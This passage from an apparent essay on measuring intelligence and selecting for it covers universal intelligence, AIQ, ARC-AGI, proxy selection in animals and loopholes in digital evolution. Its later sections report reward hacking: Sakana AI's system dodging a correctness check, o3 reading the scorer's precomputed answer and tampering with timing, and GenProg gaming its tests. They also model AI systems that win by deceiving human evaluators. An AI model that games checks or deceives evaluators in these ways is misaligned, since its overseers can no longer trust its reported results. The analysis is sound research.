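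Suppose there are only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that scores 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the others has a weighted total of 0.25. An agent that scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 has a total of 0.125 + 0.028 + 0.001, or about 0.15. The first agent has the higher total, although most people would probably call the second more intelligent.

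This example exaggerates the problem because it has only one environment of each length. If there were 111 ten-bit environments, and the specialist scored 0 and the generalist 0.9 in all of them, the generalist would be slightly ahead. But the total weight of all environments cannot exceed 1, so nearly all of an agent's score comes from a finite number of them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that environments with a complexity of four bits or less would have about 95 per cent of the weight. An agent that excelled in complex environments but was not very good in simple ones would therefore score badly.

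In theory, universal intelligence separates weak agents very well. Legg and Hutter describe a series of them, starting with one that acts at random. The next keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. It fails in an environment that rewards it for doing something different from last time, because it does not consider its own previous action. An agent whose table covers the last two steps can succeed there, but it looks only one reward ahead, so it will sit at the bottom of a playground slide for a tiny reward each turn when it could climb for no reward and get a much larger one on the way down. An agent that plans two steps ahead will climb the slide. Each agent in the series has a higher Υ than the one before. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, ranks below the agent with the simplest table because it can only play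 chess.

The measure also covers a very broad range of unfamiliar tasks, but it fails the first requirement. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, and the formula includes infinitely many environments, in each of which the interaction may never end. The theoretical agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, cannot be computed either. AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

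### How much the reference machine matters

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so an agent's universal intelligence depends on the reference machine. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, because the new machine can run a translator for the old one. The weights can still change a lot, since a ten-bit translator can divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

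*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) showed how to rig the measure in favour of any environment, such as chess. On Hibbard's machine, the one-bit program 1 produces chess. Programs that start with between one and ten 0s followed by a 1 never finish, and every ordinary program starts with eleven 0s. Chess then has a weight of one half and all other environments together have less than a thousandth, so Deep Blue would score close to the maximum.

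Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, went further and concluded that the score is "entirely subjective". For any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. That machine puts most of the weight on an environment that gives no further reward to any agent once it departs from the chosen agent's behaviour. Another choice of weights can give AIXI a score near the minimum.

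One of their examples would make a particularly bad fitness function. A single environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, and the agent's first action there leads either to the maximum reward for ever or to none. An agent scores above 0.999 if it always makes the right first move and below 0.001 if it always makes the wrong one, so nothing else it does matters much. Within a few generations, selection would produce agents that make the right first move, and their scores could then hardly improve.

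These machines are contrived, and Legg and Hutter expect that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. But nobody has found a principled way to identify the natural one. Leike and Hutter point out that requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't help much, because someone still has to choose the standard.

They also proved that a lookup table can come arbitrarily close to the maximum score. Later rewards count for less and less, so the table only needs to list what AIXI would do in a finite number of early steps. The philosopher Ned Block had raised a similar objection to the Turing test, imagining a machine that passes by looking up its answers in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how an agent works inside, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. This seems fair for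 the full measure, where the table would be impossibly large, but less convincing for a practical test with a fixed list of environments, which a table of modest size might cover.

### No free lunch

Giving every environment the same weight could leave all agents with the same score. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods that never try the same point twice do equally well when averaged over all possible finite problems. Bruce Edmonds argued that this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, makes universal intelligence impossible.

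A small example shows why equal weights have this effect. An agent has to predict a hidden string of three binary digits, one at a time, and all eight strings are equally likely. Whatever digits it has seen, half of the remaining strings continue with 0 and half with 1. Every method therefore gets 1.5 digits right on average, including always expecting the opposite of the previous digit. Hibbard proved a similar result for interactive environments. If all environments with the same finite number of internal states have equal weight, and none ever returns to an earlier state, then every agent has the same measured intelligence.

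The theorem does not apply to universal intelligence, because Legg and Hutter do not weight environments equally. Real environments are not uniformly distributed over all logically possible ones either. Dropped cups fall today as they did yesterday, and an animal can usually learn something from where it last found food. Suppose that 000 and 111 each have a probability of one quarter, and the other six strings share the rest equally. An agent that predicts each digit will repeat the previous one now gets 1.83 digits right on average, while one that predicts each digit will differ gets 1.17.

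So the theorem allows for general intelligence, but only relative to a disputable assumption about which environments are likely. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. Hibbard observes that the razor applies to answers, whereas the programs in the formula are questions. Longer programs are harder questions, so perhaps they should count for more.

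His remedy is to write the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, and to set both a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum prevents a few tiny environments from dominating the score. The numerical variables make the environments more like the physical world, where similar actions usually have similar results. An experimenter who wants agents that are useful on Earth has good reason to build in such assumptions. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody should want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, because an agent that starts with knowledge of our environment will drive better.

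### Sampling environments at random

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into a test that a computer can run, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test generates environments by writing programs at random, and an agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sample. Each extra random bit halves the chance of producing a particular program, so short programs turn up more often and their weights don't have to be calculated. This saves an enormous amount of computation. The earlier C-test did calculate complexities, which meant running more than two trillion programs for a single program of 15 symbols.

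Legg and Veness used BF, a simple programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces random values. Each program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond, because some programs never finish. They ran each program both as it was and with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero.

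They compared six agents, mostly on 10,000 sampled environments each. With 100,000 interactions per environment, the agents ranked as they expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that only tracks the average reward for each action, and then by three versions of a standard reinforcement-learning method. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, scored highest. It learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter trials, but giving it more time to plan consistently raised its score. Small changes to the reference machine, such as using 2, 10 or 20 symbols on its tape instead of 5, did not change the overall pattern.

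AIQ therefore meets the first requirement, and it can distinguish between weak agents. It may also require little enough computation to use as a fitness function. Testing one agent in 10,000 environments, with 100,000 interactions in each, takes a billion interactions, so testing a million candidates would take 10^15. If each agent is a neural network with a billion weights, and each interaction takes about two operations per weight, the total is 2 × 10^24 operations. That is well below the 5 × 10^26 operations used in the largest known training run, though a million candidates may be far too few to evolve a network of that size.

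Selection only requires finding out which of two agents is better, and this takes far fewer environments if both agents are tested on the same ones. Suppose that agents' scores have a standard deviation of 40 points between environments, and that two agents truly differ by 1 point. If each has its own random sample, they need about 3,200 environments each before the typical error in the measured difference falls to 1 point. If they face the same environments, and their scores there have a correlation of 0.9, 320 are enough. The experimenter can draw a fresh sample for each generation, so that agents gain little by memorising old environments.

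It is doubtful whether AIQ measures what people mean by intelligence. The choice of language affects which skills count. Legg and Veness explain that a machine resembling the language Lisp would favour environments built on lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. The weighting was less extreme than one might expect from the 95 per cent estimate. Nearly 40 per cent of the environments they kept had programs of ten symbols or fewer, and many had 20 or more. But the shortest programs were not very interesting, and many with around 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible even to Legg and Veness. They also cite a related test, with simpler environments, in which people did no better than a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. An agent bred for AIQ might become extremely good at short BF programs without getting any closer to understanding a conversation.

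### A test that adjusts its difficulty

A fixed sample of environments wastes effort, because a weak agent learns nothing from the hard ones and a strong agent finds the easy ones trivial. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed what they called an anytime test, which adapts to the agent and which the tester can stop at any time, though the result is more accurate the longer it runs.

They remove environments in which all agents would score the same, such as those that always give the same reward. They also require that the agent be able to affect its future rewards at every point. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and random behaviour must average zero, so an agent gains nothing just by acting quickly. To make complexity computable, they define it as the length of the program plus the logarithm of its longest response time.

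The test begins at a complexity of 1 and gives the agent one microsecond in the first environment. After each environment, the time limit grows by half, and the complexity rises or falls by a fraction equal to half the agent's average reward. For example, an agent that averages 0.5 at complexity 8 moves up to complexity 10. If it then averages −0.5, it drops to 7.5. After about 35 environments, the time limit exceeds one second, so the same test can suit both a fast program and a person. No environment appears twice. The final score is the average reward over all the environments.

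Making the change in difficulty proportional to the reward also blocks an obvious way to cheat. If any negative reward lowered the difficulty by a full level, an agent could score almost 1 on an easy environment, deliberately score −0.01 on the next to get back to the easy ones, and repeat this for an average of about 0.5. With the proportional rule, the agent has to take large negative rewards to return to the easy levels.

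Starting with trivial problems and moving up is close to what Legg proposed, and it lets one test cover a very wide range of ability. The drawback for selection, compared with AIQ, is that two candidates soon face different environments, which makes comparing them noisier. Preparing the environments takes a lot of computing, but it only has to be done once. When Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed the test, it was an open question how long it would need to assess a human or an ape reliably. The doubt about AIQ applies here too, because the result still depends on the kind of environments the tester generates.

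### Efficiency of learning

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, objected to measuring skill at all. A developer can buy almost any amount of skill at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone shows little about the system's intelligence. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. For a system that reaches a given level of skill, the core of his formula is roughly

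generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty measures how far a good solution goes beyond what the training examples provide. Priors are the useful information the system starts with, and experience is the useful information it receives while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at equally difficult tasks. If one used ten units of priors and experience and the other used a thousand, the first is a hundred times as intelligent by this measure. The full formula averages over tasks and possible courses of training.

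In theory, this makes memorised answers worthless, since they count as priors or experience. A population that evolves on a set of tasks builds knowledge of them into its genotypes, and Chollet's measure would count that knowledge against the agents. Selection would have to favour agents that learn new things quickly from little information, much as Turing wanted. But the formula defines its terms through Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it either.

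Chollet's practical test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas that children acquire early, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Some puzzles are kept secret so that developers cannot prepare for them.

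A computer can mark the answers instantly, but the test is almost useless for comparing very weak agents. An answer counts only if every cell is right, and a 10 by 10 grid with ten possible colours has 10^100 possible answers. Practically every program in a random population would score zero. Giving marks for each correct cell would produce a gradient, but in many puzzles most cells do not change, so an agent could do quite well by copying the input.

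The puzzles also turned out to be more open to other methods than Chollet had intended. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet et al., 2024) reports that the entries to a 2020 competition together solved 49 per cent of one secret set, mainly by brute-force search over combinations of hand-written operations. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 per cent on another secret set, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computation. The extra computation matters less under Chollet's definition than one might expect, because his formula counts information rather than computing time.

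A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts, but the best AI systems at first scored a few per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6 per cent in February 2026. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the goal, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The leading models scored below 1 per cent at launch, though developers have released considerably stronger models since.

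ARC-AGI has stayed unfamiliar only because people keep designing new versions. Keeping it unfamiliar would be harder in an evolutionary search, since a million evaluations on the same few hundred puzzles give selection many chances to favour agents that suit those puzzles. The experimenter would need a generator that keeps producing new kinds of puzzle, and the agents could adapt to the generator itself if it followed a fixed recipe.

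### Judging real work

The most direct way to test whether an agent can do many different things is to have it try them. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) does this with 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025, though newer models have done much better.

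These scores are closer than scores on random BF programs to what most people want from a generally intelligent machine. The projects vary widely, and a finished product is harder to fake than a short conversation, although judges can still miss faults or be impressed by appearances. But human judging takes far too much time for an evolutionary search. Even if judges spent only ten minutes on each project, assessing one candidate would take 40 hours, and a single generation of 1,000 candidates would take about 20 working years. Replacing the judges with a program would reduce the human time needed, but selection would then favour whatever that program scored highly.

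The index also fails, as ARC-AGI does, to distinguish among the weakest agents. The best agents of 2025 were already the result of enormous training runs, and they failed nearly every project. Agents that cannot yet read the instructions would all score zero, including any that had just taken a useful first step.

An experimenter could change measures as evolution proceeds, selecting the early generations on AIQ, later ones on newly generated puzzles, and only a few finalists on paid work. Each measure would then apply to agents that it can tell apart, and only a few agents would need human judges. The plan assumes that the agents with the best scores at one stage are good parents for the next, which nobody has shown. Fogel's signal predictors give a small reason for doubt, because they did well at the task they had evolved for but could not sort the same signals into families.

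## Why selecting on a score need not select for intelligence

None of these measures meets all five requirements, so an experimenter who wants to evolve intelligence has to select on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in its place, such as a test score, brain size or speed in a maze. Selection acts only on the proxy, so intelligence need not rise with it.

### Four agents and a flawed test

Suppose an experimenter wants to select for capability but sees only each agent's score, which is the sum of its capability and its unwanted skill at exploiting the test.

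| Agent | Capability | Skill at exploiting the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The mean score is 5.5 and the mean capability is 3.5. If each agent leaves copies in proportion to its score, the expected mean score rises to (25 + 49 + 16 + 36) / 22, or about 5.73. The expected mean capability is (25 + 28 + 12 + 12) / 22, which is still 3.5. The whole gain comes from exploiting skill, whose expected mean rises from 2 to about 2.23. The experimenter sees the scores rise but cannot tell from them that her agents are no more capable than before.

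By the Price equation, average capability changes in proportion to the covariance between capability and score. That covariance is the variance of capability (1.25) plus the covariance of capability with skill at exploiting the test (−1.25). The sum is zero, so selecting on the score does not change average capability. More capable agents gain points for their capability, but in this population they lose as many, on average, because they are worse at exploiting the test.

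Stronger selection can reduce capability. If the experimenter keeps only the two highest scorers, B and D, the mean score rises to 6.5 but mean capability falls to 3. If the experimenter instead closes the loophole by making capability the whole score, one round of proportional selection raises mean capability to 3.86.

The cancellation is exact because of the numbers used, but two ways of earning points are often negatively related. Selection tends to produce this pattern. Once all the surviving agents score about 7, an agent with a capability of 5 must have an exploiting skill of about 2, and one with a capability of 2 must have an exploiting skill of about 5.

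Even a perfect score would not guarantee that the best design wins. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reviews a biological model in which mutation keeps knocking offspring off a fitness peak. If the peak is shaped like a bell curve, a population living on it grows in the long run at the rate

λ = f × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

where f is the height of the peak, d is the number of dimensions in which genotypes vary, and ν is the variance of mutations divided by the square of the peak's width. Take two dimensions and a peak of height 10 that is only as wide as a typical mutation, so that ν is 1. The growth rate is 3.8. A peak of height 6 that is five times as wide has a ν of 0.04 and a growth rate of 4.9, so the population on the lower peak takes over. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed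 it. An intelligent design that most mutations ruin could lose in the same way to a mediocre one that tolerates them.

### Rats bred for a maze

Animal breeders have already tried selecting for proxies of intelligence. In the best-known attempt, the psychologist Robert Tryon at the University of California began with a random sample of 142 rats. He ran each rat 19 times through a maze with 17 blind alleys and counted how often it entered one (Tryon, 1942, *Individual Differences*). He then bred the rats that made the fewest errors with each other, did the same with those that made the most, and repeated this with their descendants. The two lines differed little in the first generation. According to the overview *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, the "bright" and "dull" lines had almost separated after seven generations, and further selection did not widen the gap.

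The maze score was very consistent. Tryon estimated its reliability at 0.99, where 1 would mean that a second, equivalent set of runs ranked the rats identically. When rats relearned the maze months later, they ranked in much the same order as before.

The experimenters' expectations are a poor explanation of Tryon's results, though some psychologists have suspected them. In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode told students that ordinary rats were maze-bright or maze-dull, and the supposedly bright ones did better. *Tryon’s Rat Experiment* points out that this effect was small and barely significant, and that Tryon used automatic equipment so that nobody handled the rats during testing. Expectations also would not have built up over generations, as the difference between Tryon's lines did.

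The lines clearly differed by inheritance, but this doesn't show which trait had been selected. Tryon ran 141 unselected rats through a second maze with 20 blind alleys, and their errors in the two mazes correlated at 0.77. Researchers at Stanford, also using unselected rats, compared maze errors with how well rats learned to escape a box by working three treadles and to choose between a light path and a dark one. Both correlations were zero, although each test was reliable. Tryon concluded that rats have many separate learning abilities and no general one.

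If the skills are equally heritable and the inherited differences show these same correlations, then breeding that raises the average maze score by one standard deviation should improve performance in the second maze by about 0.77 standard deviations and leave performance in the treadle box unchanged.

Tests of the selected lines fit this fairly well. In 1949 L. V. Searle published a comparison of bright and dull rats on some thirty measures. The bright rats had no general advantage in learning, and the dull rats did as well or better on several tasks. Much of the difference seemed to be in motivation and temperament. The bright rats were keener on food, for example, and parts of the apparatus frightened the dull ones. Tryon had also noticed that the dull rats were more upset inside the maze and the bright ones more upset outside it. W. T. Heron bred a separate pair of lines for maze learning,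 and they differed somewhat in a second maze, but not in activity, hunger, reflexes or brain weight.

Tryon still thought that the bright rats had a real mental advantage, an ability to form an abstract sense of direction and distance. He removed four sections of the maze for a group of 76 trained rats, which broke the learned chain of movements, and the rats kept nearly the same ranking. Turning off the lights made little difference in other groups. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, are more sceptical, pointing out that a rat could get through the maze by learning a series of turns, or perhaps by following the scent of earlier rats, without any mental map of it. When Edward Tolman and colleagues offered Tryon's rats a new shortcut to food in 1946, about equal numbers of bright and dull rats took it. That is weak evidence, though, because the shortcut test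 is doubtful. Animals or people chose the shortcut more often than chance in only 17 per cent of the 47 experiments that Duvelle and Grieves reviewed.

After seventy years of argument, researchers still don't agree on what Tryon selected for, even though his error counts had a reliability of 0.99. An error count doesn't distinguish a rat that has worked out the layout of the maze from a calm, hungry rat with a good memory for turns.

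### Bigger brains and quicker flies

A proxy can also be a physical trait. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search* reports that the third-generation males tested from the large-brained lines had brains 13.8 per cent heavier than those from the small-brained lines. The researchers gave the males two weeks to learn a maze with a female at the end. Both groups got faster, but the large-brained males improved at a higher rate. Part of that difference could be catching up, because they may have started slightly slower.

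So selecting for brain size did seem to improve at least one kind of learning, but in earlier work on the same lines, the large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced fewer young.

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected fruit flies for their ability to learn. They gave the flies two fruit-flavoured foods, one of which contained bitter quinine. Some hours later they offered both foods without quinine, and bred from eggs the flies laid on the food that had not been bitter. From about the fifteenth generation, the flies were markedly better at avoiding the food that had been bitter. They also learned better when tested with foods new to the experiment, so the improvement was not just an inherited dislike of one flavour. But when food was short, their larvae competed less well than larvae from unselected lines.

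These disadvantages help explain why natural selection did not make every animal cleverer. An experimenter who feeds her animals well removes much of the disadvantage and can push a trait further than natural selection would. She can also miss a disadvantage that does not affect her score. For instance, a digital agent could become very slow or waste memory if the fitness function did not penalize either.

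### Hens and the unit of selection

Poultry breeders who wanted more eggs per farm bred from the hens that laid the most. Even this seemingly close proxy can favour aggression, because a hen in a crowded cage can also lay more than her neighbours by pecking them away from the food. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* describes how breeding for individual output produced hens that would peck each other to death unless farmers clipped their beaks or caged them separately.

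William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, kept related hens together and bred from the best cages instead of the best individual birds. After six generations, average survival rose from 160 to 348 days, and the mass of eggs per bird rose from 5.3 to 13.3 kilograms. By 58 weeks of age, 20 per cent of the selected hens had died, compared with 54 per cent of a control group and 89 per cent of a commercial line with unclipped beaks.

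Muir still selected for eggs, but he now counted the whole group's eggs, so a hen that killed her neighbours lowered her own group's score. The same choice between scoring individuals and scoring groups arises when artificial agents share an environment. If the agents compete for a limited supply of reward, selecting the highest-scoring individuals may favour those that are good at hindering others, even if none of them become better at the task.

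Simple selection often works. One reader replied to the post that the hen experiment was designed to bring out this effect and used unusually small cages, and that most breeders ignore such interactions and still get higher yields every year. The post reports that American milk output per cow doubled between 1905 and 1965 and has doubled again since. Intelligence is harder to measure than milk output, which is hard to fake, and an agent can do well on an intelligence test in many ways without being intelligent.

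### Loopholes in digital evolution

Researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures meet such alternatives all the time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from the field. In one, Peter Krcah wanted creatures that could jump, and scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still and could not jump. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which could not jump either. Instead, they kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole high into the air, for scores nearly ten times as good as before.

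A program called GenProg uses evolution to repair faulty software, and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Given a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, and an empty list has none out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely the output matched a set of target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate a perfect score.

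Charles Ofria's experiment is the most relevant to testing for intelligence. Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he ran the mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it had become faster. Copying rates levelled off, then began to rise again, because the test environment always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria then randomised the inputs to match the main environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the organisms now performed these only some of the time, so some fast ones passed the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

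In Ofria's organisms, selection kept mutations that happened to respond to the test inputs and removed the rest. The organisms did not understand the test or intend to mislead anyone.

Lehman and colleagues suggest that loopholes are common because they are often simpler than the real task. Falling over takes less machinery than walking, so a blind search is likely to find falling first. Their collection cannot show how often this happens, because they chose its 32 stories from more than 90 submissions for being surprising. In most of the stories, though not all, the experimenters eventually closed the loophole. One team of physicists used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the team corrected its energy model, the next results broke a different physical law, and the team gave up.

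The experimenters usually caught these exploits by looking, because anyone can see that a falling pole is not jumping. It is much harder to see whether an agent reasoned its way to an answer or reached it some other way, and harder still if the agent is more capable than the experimenter.

Systems built on language models find similar loopholes. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that evolved faster programs for graphics chips, using language models to write the variants. The company later acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the scoring code that let some programs avoid the correctness check. That June, the evaluation group METR described a case in which OpenAI's o3 model was given the task of writing a fast program. The model searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing. Developers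 have closed many such loopholes, but agents in 2026 still find new ones.

### Tests that stay the same

A test with no mistakes in it can also mislead, because the top score may be due to luck. Suppose 1,000 candidates guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions. They will average about 50 correct answers, but the best of them will probably get about 66. An experimenter who selects that candidate as the most knowledgeable should expect it to get only about 50 on 100 new questions.

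Repeated selection can raise a score without improving general ability. Suppose a candidate is only a list of 100 random yes-or-no answers, and each mutation flips one of them. A hill climber that keeps every change that raises the score will reach full marks after about 450 attempts, because each change in the score reveals whether one answer is right. The resulting list still has no ability to answer a new question. This is overfitting, in which a search adapts to the particular examples used for scoring instead of the wider task they represent.

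Experimenters usually hold back some questions and use them only to check the result. But if an experimenter runs her search many times and keeps the run that does best on the held-back questions, she is selecting on them too. Using new questions in every generation is safer, provided they differ in the right ways.

An experiment by Kai Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, also in Lehman and colleagues' collection, shows how easily selecting on a score can fail to select for intelligence. They wanted neural networks that learn during their lifetimes which objects are food and which are poison, so they reassigned the objects at random in every generation to prevent networks from inheriting the answers. Networks with almost no connections evolved and performed perfectly while ignoring most of what they could sense. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, and the networks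 did the opposite of whatever had last been right. Shuffling the order removed this solution.

### How old problems can prepare for new ones

Selection found a pattern that stayed the same even though the objects changed in every generation. But selection can build an ability only if the conditions that reward it recur over many generations. If intelligence includes the ability to solve new problems, which by definition have not occurred before, how could it evolve?

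The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby raised this puzzle in 2002. Some of their colleagues hold that general intelligence is an adaptation to novelty. Satoshi Kanazawa, for example, argued that new problems could have selected for general intelligence if they came up often enough, with a different one each time. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, calls this a contradiction, because novelty means conditions do not recur.

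Koenigshofer answers that new problems are new only in their details. Certain abstract relations recur in nearly all of them: similar things tend to behave similarly, some events go together, and causes come before their effects. These relations have held in every generation, so selection could build them into brains. An animal that uses them can handle a plant or predator that none of its ancestors met.

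The disagreement is partly about words. A steady supply of different problems is a recurring condition, which seems to be what Kanazawa meant. But selection can work only on something the problems have in common, and only Koenigshofer says what that is. Koenigshofer's answer fits the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no method can outperform another if new problems are completely unrelated to old ones. It also fits Mery and Kawecki's flies, which inherited a better ability to connect a flavour with bitterness and could use it on flavours new to them. The argument remains theoretical, and does not show how much intelligence selection on such relations can produce in an animal, or why it produced so much more in humans than in crows.

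This suggests that an experimenter should vary everything she wants the agents to ignore and keep constant only the relations she wants them to use. In the food experiment, the intended relation was that an object that had been poisonous once would be poisonous again within the same lifetime, but the alternating order was just as constant and much easier to use. This approach is difficult because the experimenter has to notice every such regularity herself.

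### Deception and the goals of evolved agents

When people do the scoring, agents can also gain by misleading them. Harris models AI systems that design their own successors, with people deciding how much computing power each design's successors receive. That share is the design's fitness. Fitness need not rise over time, because programs can design worse successors. Harris therefore assumes that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which from then on only copies itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest reachable value, because locked copies of the best designs outgrow everything else.

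Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. Programs pass on the two traits independently, and in the long run both reach their maximum. If capability can contribute at most 10 points and deception at most 4, average fitness approaches 14, which a program can reach only by maximizing both.

Capability did not rise among the four agents at the start of this section, because the more capable ones were worse at exploiting the test and no new combinations of the two traits appeared. In Harris's model every combination is possible, so deception does not hold capability back. This might make deception harder to notice, since an evaluator who checked whether the systems were improving would find that they were.

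Much depends on the two traits being independent. Suppose instead that each program divides ten units of effort between them, and that a unit of deception earns two points while a unit of capability earns one. The fittest program then puts all its effort into deception. If careful evaluators make deception so difficult that a unit earns only half a point, the fittest program puts all its effort into capability. Harris recommends replacing human judgement with objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. This should remove the advantage of deceiving people, but Harris accepts that other exploits would remain. GenProg, for example, passed entirely objective tests with an empty list.

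Selecting on a perfect measure of capability, with no loopholes and nobody to deceive, would make agents more capable, but it would not determine what they use their capability for. A score depends on what an agent does in the tests, so selection cannot separate two goals that lead to the same behaviour there. If the lamp in the first section's robot experiment also gives off heat, a robot that seeks warmth scores as well as one that seeks light. The difference appears only when heat and light come from different places, as in a room with a radiator.

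Natural selection produced a similar gap in people between what was selected for and what they want. It favoured ancestors who left descendants, which they did largely because they wanted things such as sweet food and sex. Many people today use contraception and eat more sugar than is good for them. These desires were more closely tied to reproductive success in the conditions where they evolved than they are now.

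Harris treats this as a difference between a program's fitness and its utility, which is how much good it does for people. If the average utility of programs with a given fitness is limited and changes smoothly with fitness, then the expected utility of the whole population settles at the average utility of programs with the highest fitness. The mathematics does not determine whether that level is high or low. If a single program could do unlimited harm, the expected utility could be disastrous even when nearly the whole population was as fit as possible.

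An experimenter can add tests in which different goals lead to different behaviour. These tests help only with the differences she thinks of, and only if the agents behave in the tests as they would elsewhere, which Ofria's organisms did not. A goal that doesn't affect the score can spread by chance, or because the agents that have it are capable for other reasons.

### Why next-word prediction worked

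Predicting text is a crude proxy for intelligence, but it has succeeded where many others failed, and that needs explaining. Language models learn mostly this way, and their score is how much probability they gave to the token that came next. This score is not a measure of intelligence. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models scored better than people, who were far more capable in almost every other way. Yet training models to improve this score has produced ones that translate, explain and write programs and, with further training, have proved new theorems.

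Fogel's machines also predicted the next symbol, sixty years earlier, and learned nothing beyond the sequence they were given. One difference is that knowledge of primes is what helps predict a string that marks prime numbers, while almost any knowledge that people have written down helps predict text. Being able to add helps predict the last figure on a shop receipt, and following an argument helps predict its next line. No one had to list these skills or decide how much each should count.

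Like Mahoney's compression test, prediction rewards very small improvements. In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated how much uncertainty remains about the next character in English text containing only letters and spaces.

| What the predictor knows | Bits of uncertainty per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.76 |
| How common each letter is | 4.03 |
| The previous letter | 3.32 |
| The previous two letters | 3.1 |
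| What a human reader knows, given 100 characters | roughly 0.6 to 1.3 |

The early gains in the table have little to do with intelligence. Among very weak predictors, the better ones just capture more spelling patterns. Simple statistics can't bring the figure close to the human range, and lowering it further depends more and more on grammar, facts and reasoning. Most of the proxies in this section got worse under heavy selection because it favored easier ways to score well. In text prediction, the easy ways come first and are soon exhausted, so the proxy gets better as training continues.

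Cheating is also difficult, because the text already exists and a model cannot influence it. Memorising the text is mostly impractical because there is so much of it. Meta trained the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 for each weight. Developers generally show a model most passages only once or a few times, so nearly every prediction is a test on new material, which is the best protection against overfitting. Models memorise passages that appear very often, but those passages account for a small part of the score.

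Finally, backpropagation could make much better use of all this than evolutionary search has so far. The text predictor that Sarkar and colleagues evolved was selected on the same kind of proxy, but it reached only 3.40 bits per byte, a score typical of predictors that mainly capture spelling. Next-word prediction may therefore be a good proxy that evolution cannot optimize far enough to benefit from, at least without much larger populations or a better starting point. Nobody has cleanly measured how much the text, the scoring and the gradients each contributed to the success.

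The proxy has limits even for gradient training. It rewards a model for predicting what the author wrote, so if the author made a mistake, the model scores better by predicting the mistake than the right answer. It also doesn't determine the model's goals, since a model has to continue a swindler's letter as convincingly as an honest one. Developers therefore train their models further on other scores, such as human ratings or the number of tests a program passes. These scores can reward work that is better than anything in the training text, but because they depend on the model's own output, the model can also raise them by exploiting loopholes like the one that o3 found.

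## Why a test of intelligence can mislead the search for it

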